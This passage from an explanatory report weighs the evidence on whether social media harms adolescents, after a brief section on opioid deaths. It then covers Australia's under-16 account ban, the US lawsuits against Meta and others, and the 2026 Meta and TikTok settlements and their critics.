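Naloxone and treatment must have saved some of these people, but both had been spreading gradually for years, and the fall in deaths was sudden. Another explanation is that the people at greatest risk had already died. Surveys suggest that around six million Americans have an opioid addiction, so even 105,000 deaths in a year would remove less than 2% of them. This could explain the fall only if a much smaller group faced most of the danger. That is possible, since people who inject fentanyl every day while alone run a far higher risk than people who misuse pills.

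Weaker fentanyl fits the timing of the fall in deaths better. The DEA reported that the average purity of fentanyl powder fell from 19.5% in 2023 to about 11% in 2024. Deaths in Canada, which has different drug policies and health services, began to fall at about the same time. Nobody is sure why the supply weakened. If weaker fentanyl is the main cause, deaths could rise again as soon as traffickers find new ingredients, regardless of any changes in treatment.

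### A fix that came after dependence

The crush-resistant pill might have done far more good in 1996 than in 2010. Suppose that 100 people a year become dependent by crushing a tablet. An uncrushable tablet introduced in 1996 would have prevented all 100 cases in its first year, and there would have been no existing users to switch to other drugs. After 14 years of the old tablet, 1,400 people would depend on it, ignoring deaths and recoveries. The new tablet would still prevent 100 cases a year, but if 23% of existing users switched to heroin, as in the survey, 322 people would move to a more dangerous drug almost at once.

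Those 322 people needed treatment to be available when the old tablets ran out. Purdue replaced the tablets within four days in August 2010, but doctors needed a special waiver to prescribe buprenorphine until Congress removed that requirement twelve years later.

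## Whether social media harms young people, and how much

No medical test can show that social media made a teenager depressed, so researchers have to infer its effect from surveys and experiments. They disagree about how large the effect is.

### The Haidt–Odgers dispute

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media drove a decline in adolescent mental health that began in the early 2010s. In *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), Haidt and Rausch separate two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use substantially raises adolescents' risk of mental health problems or regularly exposes them to direct harms such as sexual extortion. The "historical trends question" is whether the spread of social media was a major cause of the rise in depression and anxiety. They conclude that the platforms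 are unsafe and were a substantial cause of the rise, though they consider the second conclusion harder to establish.

They compare themselves to lawyers in a civil trial, who only have to show that harm is more likely than not. They think this standard is fair because children would lose little by waiting until 16 for an account if the platforms turned out to be safe. That is a reason to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't strengthen the causal evidence.

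In *The great rewiring*, a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) wrote that the book's claim about an epidemic of mental illness was "not supported by science". She pointed instead to conditions such as violence, discrimination, economic hardship and social isolation. She argued that where studies find a link over time, it suggests that young people with existing problems use the platforms more, or differently. She also feared that blaming social media would distract people from the real causes. This is a version of Chater and Loewenstein's worry about displacement, in which a product remedy crowds out social ones.

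Causes can combine, so both could be partly right. Their dispute is mainly about social media as a whole, while lawsuits and laws often depend on narrower claims:

- Social media in general harms young people. Surveys, trials and natural experiments bear on this.
- A particular design feature, such as autoplay, harms them. To test this, someone has to change the feature and leave the rest of the platform alone.
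- Social media harmed this person. The evidence includes medical records, messages and the order of events.

### Why correlations mislead

Heavy users of social media have worse mental health on average, but depression may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, and bullying at school could cause both. Studies that follow the same people over time help a little to separate these explanations. Haidt and Rausch cite one study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use predicted a later increase in symptoms such as anxiety and depression. They accept that other studies find effects in both directions.

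Most studies also rely on people's own estimates of their use. Parry and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of only about 0.38 between the media use people reported and the use their devices logged. Random errors in these estimates make a real link between use and unhappiness look weaker, but if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the link will look too strong.

Researchers' choices also affect the results, because a large survey offers many ways to measure technology use and wellbeing. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) reports a specification curve analysis, which tries many defensible combinations of these choices and shows the whole range of results. Across three surveys with a total of 355,358 American and British adolescents, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing,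 equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Wearing glasses had a more negative association with wellbeing than technology use did.

That result combines many kinds of technology, many measures of wellbeing, and both sexes. Haidt and Rausch object that such "blending" hides the harm. They cite a reanalysis that found much larger associations among girls when it looked only at social media use and only at depression and anxiety. Hancock and colleagues (2022) combined 226 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and a mixed measure of wellbeing, but 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety. Haidt's hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the correlations do not show whether the social media use or the symptoms came first.

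A factor that explains a tiny share of the variation in an outcome can also pose a serious risk to a minority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users of social media, and 20 of them are depressed, compared with 90 of the other 900. Heavy users have twice the risk, yet heavy use explains only 0.9% of the variation in depression. If heavy use caused the whole difference, ending it would prevent 10 of the 110 cases, or 9%. The real gap may be wider for girls. Among British 14-year-old girls, those who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as those who spent less than one.

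### The arrival of Facebook and experiments in leaving it

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just received it with changes at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. Unfavourable comparisons with other students seem to have been the main reason. Students' moods did not determine when their college got Facebook, so reverse causation is unlikely. But the students were young adults using an early version of the site, mostly on computers.

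Other economists have paid people to leave social media temporarily. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had randomly chosen American adults deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and improved their wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In 2025, Allcott and another team reported a much larger experiment, conducted before the 2020 election with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users. Compared with deactivating for one week, deactivating Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and deactivating Instagram for six weeks improved it by 0.04. The Instagram benefit appeared mainly among women under 25, but that finding was exploratory.

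Pooled results depend on which trials researchers include. Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, with a margin of error that included zero. Haidt and Rausch prefer a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants, which found improvements of 0.19 for depression, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.22 for wellbeing. They argue that very short breaks cause something like withdrawal. A reanalysis of Ferguson's data found that breaks of under a week worsened mental health by 0.175 and longer ones improved it by 0.156. The withdrawal explanation is plausible, but the researchers already knew Ferguson's results when they split the data this way.

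Haidt and Rausch calculate that an improvement of 0.22 standard deviations would cut clinical depression by about a third. They use a wellbeing scale with an average near 51 and a standard deviation near 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores are normally distributed, about 77 people in 1,000 score that low. The table also shows the results of applying their method to the deactivation experiments.

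| Evidence | Improvement in standard deviations | Probable depression per 1,000 people | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 77 | None |
| Pooled trials | 0.22 | 50 | 35% |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 0.09 | 64 | 16% |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 0.06 | 68 | 11% |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 0.04 | 71 | 7% |

These figures all assume that everyone's score rises equally, and that an effect measured over a few weeks, mostly in adults, would last and apply to teenagers. Even the smallest effect would matter across a whole population. The Happier Lives Institute makes this argument about an effect of 0.09, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026).

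The trials could be wrong in either direction. Participants know they have left and may feel better because they expect to, but someone who leaves alone also loses touch with friends who stay. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. If most others on campus were leaving the platform too, the students would on average have paid to leave. A trial that removes one person at a time cannot measure the benefit of everybody leaving together.

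### How much of the historical decline it explains

Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories, which suggests a cause common to many countries. But the University of Oxford's *World Happiness Report 2026* reports that young people's wellbeing fell most in English-speaking countries, although young people elsewhere used social media about as much. Some other difference between the countries must therefore have contributed, possibly by making social media more harmful in some of them.

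Natural experiments in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened after fast broadband arrived, especially among young people. Broadband also brought games, pornography and streamed television, so these studies cannot isolate the effect of social media. One American study of an earlier period found that mental health improved, which its researchers attributed mainly to better local economies.

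School may matter more than social media. An analysis in the World Happiness Report (2026) compared the gain in life satisfaction associated with a high rather than low sense of belonging at school with the gain associated with low rather than high social media use. For girls in Britain and Ireland, the gain associated with belonging was four times as large. Across 47 countries, it was six times as large. This is also a correlation, and unhappiness may make pupils feel that they do not belong. Social media probably contributed to the decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its share.

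### Autoplay, feeds, notifications and likes

Someone who deactivates Instagram loses the feed, the like counts, the notifications and other people's posts at once, so researchers can learn little about any one feature from deactivation experiments. Experiments on single features are rarer, and many measure how long people use an app but not their mental health.

Autoplay seems to prolong viewing. In a study of 76 American Netflix users, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some turn it off, and those users watched less per day and in shorter sessions. It is uncertain whether the same holds for teenagers on TikTok.

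The results for notifications are mixed. Fitz and colleagues (2019) found that people who received their notifications in three daily batches felt better and more in control, while people who received none became more anxious about missing something. Dekker and colleagues (2024) had people disable notifications for a week and found no clear change in screen time.

Evidence on endless feeds is the most limited. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to feeds that showed the newest posts first, and those users spent much less time on the platforms. But both kinds of feed were endless, so the experiment tested only ranking, and the researchers were studying political outcomes.

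Lee and colleagues (2020) found that adolescents in a laboratory felt worse when they received fewer likes than others. Instagram tried hiding like counts, and internal slides that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 recorded no change in overall wellbeing. School districts suing Instagram's owner, Meta, cite other internal research, which found that hiding likes made users less likely to feel worse about themselves. Both findings could be true, since likes are only one source of comparison.

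When Facebook reached colleges in 2004, it had no like button or endless feed, but students' mental health still deteriorated. Those features are therefore not necessary for harm, though they may add to it by keeping people online longer. Many people want to spend less time on social media. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) let American adults set daily limits on their apps, which cut use by 16% and worked better than deposit limits did for Finnish gamblers. They estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

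### Research inside the companies

Platforms can change one feature for a million randomly chosen users, so they are better placed than anyone to settle these questions. The public has seen only part of their research, mostly through whistleblowers and lawsuits.

Documents that Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021 included a survey in which one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. Meta replied that the question concerned girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on most other problems more girls said Instagram helped than hurt. Respondents may also have misjudged what caused their feelings.

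Meta also ran an experiment in 2020 called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The company ended the work and dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative". Participants' expectations are a problem in any such trial, but Meta was unusually well placed to design a better one.

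Court filings also quote employees at length, including a Meta researcher who wrote that "IG is a drug", meaning Instagram. As with the Purdue emails, opposing lawyers chose the quotations, and a chat message shows what an employee believed, not a measured effect. Such documents are better evidence of what a company knew than of how many people it harmed, and what it knew matters in a failure-to-warn claim.

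Company data on direct harms are more persuasive, because teenagers can report a sexual threat themselves and no statistical model is needed to infer it. Snap was receiving about 10,000 reports of sexual extortion a month in 2022. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, led a survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users in which 13% of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Haidt and Rausch extrapolate this to 5.7 million American adolescents a week. That is too high even on their own assumptions, since 13% of their 39 million users is 5.1 million. The 13% figure also covers only young teenagers on Instagram. Still, even a tenth of their estimate would be a very large number, more than 500,000 adolescents a week.

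### From a population to one person

If heavy use multiplies the risk of depression by R, it causes (R − 1) ÷ R of the cases among heavy users. For the British girls, that share is 1.65 ÷ 2.65, or 62%, but only if the whole association is causal. If half of the extra risk comes from something else, the share drops to 31%, below the 50% that a plaintiff has to exceed.

Evidence about an individual can move the probability a long way from either figure. A girl whose app started recommending self-harm videos shortly before her first symptoms has a stronger case than the average heavy user, and a girl who was severely depressed before she had a phone has a weaker one. WellBeing International notes that a jury recently found Meta and Google liable for one user's illness, but that verdict doesn't measure the effect on anyone else.

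### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalty. Children may still view anything a platform shows without a login.

The platforms removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today. That is more than two for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably duplicates or dormant. Surveys show a much smaller change. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by the online safety regulator eSafety, compares what 803 children and their parents said shortly before or around the start of the ban with what they said about three months into it.

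| Children aged 10 to 15 | Baseline | Three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing | 23.3% | 33.3% |

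Children could usually keep their accounts without much ingenuity. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Claiming to be 16 or over was also common. Some activity moved to messaging services and online games. The rise in hidden use is a possible drawback, because parents cannot help with a problem they don't know about.

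Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing did not change. About 65% of children said the law had not affected them, 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one.

Independent researchers found much the same. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms after three months. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. But when the researchers compared adolescents just below and just above the age limit, they found no clear effect. They had chosen a sample size to detect a very large difference, such as 90% against 45%, so they could have missed a moderate one.

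A later survey was no more encouraging. Of 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 who answered in July 2026, 105 had kept or created a social media account, and their daily use resembled that of a group surveyed in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026).

These results are evidence about enforcement, but almost none about whether social media harms teenagers. If giving it up improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the 4.4-percentage-point fall in the share of children using restricted platforms would raise average wellbeing by about 0.009 standard deviations (0.044 × 0.2). The smallest significant changes eSafety detected in average scores were about ten times as large.

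Better enforcement would test the ban more fairly, but any benefit may also take time to appear. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start may matter as much as restricting access. If starting age matters, the children with the most to gain were too young for an account when the ban began. eSafety plans to survey the families again in late 2027.

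## How social media design reached the courts, and what the settlements changed

Australia's law keeps children from holding social media accounts but does not change how the platforms are designed. Americans who wanted to change the design mostly went to court. Section 230 would usually defeat a suit over a harmful post, but the 2021 decision on Snapchat's Speed Filter gave lawyers a model for suing over something the company itself built.

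Hundreds of these cases reached the federal courts, which grouped them into a multidistrict litigation under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California. This procedure lets one judge decide the legal questions that similar cases share. The plaintiffs included children, school districts and state attorneys general, and the defendants included Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating the digital dilemma* (2024). Another large group of cases went through California's state courts, under Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles.

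### The November 2023 ruling

The companies asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the injured children's claims outright. In a 52-page ruling on 14 November 2023, she refused to treat the companies as immune but dismissed some of the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Google, TikTok Must Face Hundreds of Addiction Suits* (2023). She thought both sides had argued too broadly, the companies by calling everything on a platform publishing and the plaintiffs by calling everything design. For each alleged defect, she considered what a company would have to do to fix it. Section 230 barred the claim if the company would have to publish its users' posts differently, and the First Amendment barred it if the company would have to change its own speech.

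| Alleged defect | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor parental controls | Survived | A company can add them without changing any post |
| Weak age checks | Survived | Checking someone's age is not publishing |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | Survived | The company would publish as before, and the user would decide when to stop |
| Accounts that are hard to delete | Survived | Deleting an account does not involve editing anyone else's posts |
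| No easy way to report predators | Survived | A company can receive a report without removing anything |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance | Survived | The companies made the filters |
| No automatic limit on session length | Barred by Section 230 | A limit would restrict when the company publishes posts |
| No automatic block at night or during school | Barred by Section 230 | The same |
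| A feed with no end | Barred by Section 230 | An end would restrict how much the company publishes |
| Algorithms that encourage compulsive use | Barred by Section 230 | Choosing which posts to show is publishing |
| Recommending children's accounts to adult strangers | Barred by Section 230 | A recommendation publishes a user's profile |
| Notifications timed to draw users back | Barred | Section 230 covers notices about users' posts, and the First Amendment covers the company's own notices |

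To survive, a claim also had to involve a product. Gonzalez Rogers compared individual features with physical goods, likening parental controls to the childproof cap on a medicine bottle. She did not decide whether a whole app is a product.

Her distinctions let a teenager sue because Instagram lacked a good timer for users to set, but not because it lacked an automatic limit. Yet an automatic limit would probably help more people, since few gamblers used voluntary limits. Section 230 thus directed a product claim towards remedies that depend on users and their parents.

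Carter (2023), in *Social Media Is Addictive. That's Not a Crime*, thought that newspapers had misread the ruling and that Silicon Valley had mostly won. He had a point about the feed and the algorithm, the features critics blame most. But the surviving claims gave the plaintiffs access to internal documents and, eventually, a trial.

The states also sued Meta under consumer protection laws. They alleged that it used features it knew were harmful and hid what it knew from the public, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's (2024) summary of their case. In October 2024 Gonzalez Rogers let most of their claims proceed, although she called Section 230 "a fairly significant limitation" on them, according to Tech Policy Press. The deception claims fared best because Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements, such as telling parents that its app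 is safe. In June 2026 she denied Meta's last attempt to end the case before trial, according to *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Kuhl took a different approach in Los Angeles. In October 2023 she ruled that the platforms were not products for strict liability purposes, but allowed negligence claims against the companies. She also read Section 230 more narrowly, so her jurors could hear about endless scroll and autoplay.

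### The verdicts of March 2026

Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles decided against Meta within a day of each other, on quite different questions.

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children and of exposing children to sexual predators. The jury had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, and how many times, but not whether Instagram had made any particular child ill. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury's $375 million penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. A judge decided the state's separate nuisance claim, which led to the $567 million order in August.

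The Los Angeles jury considered the case of one plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M., who said that she became addicted at a young age and that this led to depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled with her in January, before the trial, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing Reuters. Meta and YouTube went to trial. Her lawyer compared the swipe that refreshes a feed to the handle of a slot machine.

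Meta's lawyers pointed to her medical records, which described conflict at home, bullying and other troubles, and argued that she would have suffered much the same without Instagram. YouTube's lawyers said that she spent little time on the site and that it was more like television than social media.

Under California law, a defendant's negligence must be a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, but the harm can have several other causes. Jurors also had to decide whether the companies had failed to warn users, and Kuhl told them not to blame the companies for what other people had posted. They found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment. Meta's share was $4.2 million (70%) and YouTube's was $1.8 million (30%).

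The jurors in K.G.M.'s case were dividing responsibility between two defendants, so the shares had to add up to 100% however much her family or school had contributed. The 70% therefore does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of her illness. Each verdict changed what the companies could expect from the next trial, and a thousand awards like K.G.M.'s would cost $6 billion.

Meta and Google said they would appeal. No appeals court had settled the main legal questions when the states' trial ended in August. A lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Meta settlement could reshape social media addiction litigation* said the defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment remained unresolved, and that the New Mexico case might produce a ruling on them. YouTube avoided a second Los Angeles trial with a confidential settlement (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of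 California Trial*).

### Meta settles with the states

In mid-August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. They sought roughly $200 billion, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). On 26 August, after the jury had heard from two whistleblowers, a psychologist and, briefly, the head of Instagram, the two sides announced a settlement in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day (*Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, Mealey's, 2026).

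The settlement takes the form of a consent judgment, an agreement that a court adopts as its own order and can enforce. For ten years, Meta has to treat users differently if they are 13 to 17, or if it predicts that they are:

- They get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined.
- By default, they cannot use either app between midnight and 6 a.m.
- Push notifications stop from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays unless a supervising parent changes the setting.
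- Like counts stay hidden unless a supervising parent decides otherwise, and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery are unavailable.
- They can switch to a feed that is not personalized and shows posts in chronological order.

Meta must also give parents more tools, interrupt long sessions with prompts to pause, and, within a year, sort users into children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy.

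The first two terms are the most surprising, because they are the automatic limits that Gonzalez Rogers had said the injured children could not sue over. A defendant can agree to more than a court could impose, and Meta had reason to do so. According to Lawfare, it had warned that the litigation might cost it up to $1.4 trillion.

Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices will jointly choose an independent auditor. The auditor can inspect Meta's raw data and internal documents, and Meta must prepare a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. Meta does not have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute says that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

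That secrecy is a problem for researchers as well as parents. A compulsory two-hour limit for millions of teenagers could be the best natural experiment so far on whether heavy use harms them, particularly if Meta does not apply it in states that did not sign. Outsiders will struggle to learn much from it without the data.

### The money and the number of states

Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). It will pay nearly $5 billion of that only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar age checks, night blocks and daily limits, and also pay the states. PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* gives Meta's own figure for this conditional part, about $5.3 billion. Reports disagree about whether each rival must pay $5.3 billion or the two can split it. If the rivals accept, Meta's restrictions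 on teenagers will also tighten.

Even the full $17 billion is modest for Meta. Spread over ten years, it equals about ten days of the company's profit each year, according to the Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine*. The settlement does not end the lawsuits by individuals and school districts, so Meta may have to pay more.

News reports and press releases give the number of attorneys general as either 51 or 52. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, counts 51, from 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The higher number probably includes Texas, which reached a separate $1 billion settlement. Including that settlement also explains why JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) refers to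 $18 billion in settlements. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) uses 52 in its text and 51 in its summary.

New Mexico and Florida did not join the national settlement. Florida is still suing Meta, and its attorney general said the other states had settled for "peanuts". New Mexico had already won in court, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the national settlement was weaker than what his state had secured. He cited a ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, and stronger protection against adults who target them.

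### Endless scroll and the personalized feed

Instagram still has an endless feed, and Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that endless scroll is one of the problematic features the settlement does not address. The settlement does require Meta to prompt teenagers to pause during long sessions. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the threshold at 15 minutes of continuous scrolling.

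The algorithm also still ranks the feed during the two hours. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, complains that Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed. Europeans have had that choice for years under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the institute says there is no measurable evidence that it has made young people more satisfied or improved their wellbeing. Few people change a default, so the reminders will probably achieve little.

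The states also had their weakest legal case on these features, since Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that Section 230 protected both. That does not fully explain the omission, because she had said the same of time limits. Meta may have been more willing to give up some of teenagers' time than to redesign the product that all its users see. If so, the choice made commercial sense, because adults spend more money and their use is still unrestricted.

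The omission matters because the harm to teenagers doesn't depend only on how long they spend on an app. A two-hour limit would make a large difference to someone who spends five hours a day on Instagram, but it would not protect a girl who sees self-harm videos in her first ten minutes.

### TikTok settles with Alabama

TikTok settled with one state, Alabama, on 25 September 2026, days before a trial. *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (CNA, 2026) and *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal* (Mallon, 2026) reported the main terms.

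| Term | Meta, with 51 attorneys general | TikTok, with Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed payment | About $12.2 billion | $116.2 million |
| Conditional payment | About $5 billion | $183.8 million |
| Condition | Rivals accept similar limits and pay | Enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok |
| Daily limit for teenagers | Two hours across both apps | Two hours |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default | Overnight curfew |
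| Pauses | Prompts during continuous scrolling | Pauses after 15 minutes of use |
| Feed | Personalized unless the teenager switches | An end to the customized "For You" page |

Keller, a lawyer who compared the full documents, found TikTok's commitments fairly weak next to Meta's, even where the wording was similar. TikTok's terms look stricter in the last row, but headline terms are a poor guide to an agreement this long because so much depends on definitions and exceptions.

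Jones (2026) reported in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* that Alabama would collect the full $300 million if 40 other attorneys general signed similar agreements in time. Alabama therefore has a financial reason to recommend TikTok's terms to other states. Most of those states also signed Meta's settlement, and they collect its conditional money only if TikTok's obligations are substantially equivalent to Meta's. If TikTok's terms are too weak to meet that standard, a state that accepts them may gain money from TikTok but risk losing the conditional money from Meta.

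YouTube and Snap have settled with individual plaintiffs, but neither appears to have reached a comparable settlement with a state. A teenager in Alabama could spend two hours on Instagram, two on TikTok and the rest of the evening on YouTube.

### How much rests on parents

Parental controls extend the user framing to the family, making parents responsible if a child spends too long on an app. The companies have offered such tools for years, but few families use them. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenage accounts were linked to its parental tools, out of roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%.

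Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts too much emphasis on these controls and too little on the design choices that keep children on the platforms. "We shouldn't have to rely on parents policing their kids," she said.

Her criticism is only partly right. The older tools gave a child no protection until a parent acted, whereas most of the settlement's protections apply from the start. A parent's main power is now to loosen them, so a child whose parents do nothing gets the stricter version. Her criticism fits the personalized feed much better, because the default there still favours the company.

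The controls may also be easy to evade, as Australia's age limit has been. Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the settlement but asked about ways around the parental controls. Meta does have to look for teenagers who try to get around the time limits, which a parent could not do.

### Speech and privacy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes the settlement for almost the opposite reason. Greene (2026), in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, objects that Meta has to estimate every user's age, including adults', to find the teenagers. Only a parent can lift the restrictions on a teenager, and that parent then learns a great deal about whom the teenager talks to and what they do online. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, that could be worse than the harm the settlement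 is meant to prevent.

If Meta's age estimation wrongly classed 2% of adults as teenagers, 2 million of every 100 million adult users would face a curfew until they proved their age, perhaps with an identity document. Looser checks would spare most of these adults but let more children avoid the curfew.

Supporters can correctly reply that a company can't protect teenagers without knowing which users are teenagers, but this doesn't answer the objection about parents. A time limit requires an age estimate, not parental access to a teenager's contacts, so the states could have asked for age estimates without that access. Time limits might also cut teenagers off from support at night, which is partly why lawmakers have hesitated to require lockouts, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

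### Getting by consent what a law could not require

Keller objects mainly to the use of private settlements. She argues that the First Amendment bars many of the laws states have proposed and many of the claims attorneys general have brought. A private settlement lets a government get the same result without a court deciding whether it is constitutional. The people most affected, including teenagers, have no real chance to object.

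In 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the part of a California law that would have made platforms hide like counts from minors by default, because the rule restricted a particular kind of content. A year later Meta agreed to hide them for teenagers across most of the country. The settlement's time limits also go further than most state laws, which have generally dealt with overnight notifications and voluntary limits, according to the IAPP.

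Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate platform design. That goes too far, because a company may agree to something the government could not have ordered, just as a person may agree in a settlement never to discuss a dispute.

The stronger reply is that Meta had lawyers, knew its rights and chose to settle. It could have made the same design changes without a lawsuit, and users would have had no First Amendment complaint. Lawfare answers that Meta can give up its own rights but not those of the millions who speak and read on its platforms, and that the threat of ruinous damages meant its choice was not entirely free. Courts have not decided which view is right, and may never do so if everyone who can afford to litigate has settled.

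Keller also objects to the conditional payments. She found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Minnesota, for example, will receive $214 million, plus up to $93 million more if TikTok and YouTube accept the rules, which gives its attorney general a financial stake in their decision.

Meta defends the arrangement by arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." This is the market version of the structural framing, and Meta asks its rivals to accept the same limits. But Meta negotiated those limits itself. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* feared that the terms would become a barrier to new platforms that do not depend on keeping people's attention. Meta can afford an age-assurance system and annual audits far more easily than a start-up can.

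### The case for enforceable defaults

Supporters mostly accept that the settlement is incomplete, and compare it with what existed before. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, but could have weakened them at any time. Now a court can punish the company if it does. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) also emphasizes speed, with the first changes due within months. A verdict would have led to years of appeals, which Meta might have won.

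James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, said Meta settled because of the evidence at trial and pending legislation in California. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said young people had demanded these protections for years. Their argument is strongest for the time limits, which work without any effort from a teenager or a parent, and weakest for the optional feed.

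Arturo Béjar, the former Meta employee who surveyed Instagram users about unwanted sexual advances, testified at the trial. He called the settlement a significant milestone but wanted "effectiveness obligations", under which Meta would have to show that harm had fallen. That would be a better test than checking whether Meta had installed the required features, since a company can install a feature that nobody uses.

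### Legislation in California and Europe

Unlike a settlement, a statute can cover the whole market. California's first law on addictive feeds, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving minors a personalized feed without a parent's consent, and restricts notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days. Meta's settlement uses the same hours. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the law's rule on like counts but let most of the rest stand. The court left companies able to challenge the law again as it applies to their own feeds.

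In September 2026 California added a law on addictive features for users under 16. It also applies to companies that have not settled, including any new rival, so it avoids Keller's objection to private bargains. Unlike a settlement, however, it is open to constitutional challenge. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that a rule about how a platform works is more likely to survive such a challenge than a rule about what it displays, but the court has not decided whether a personalized feed is the company's own protected speech.

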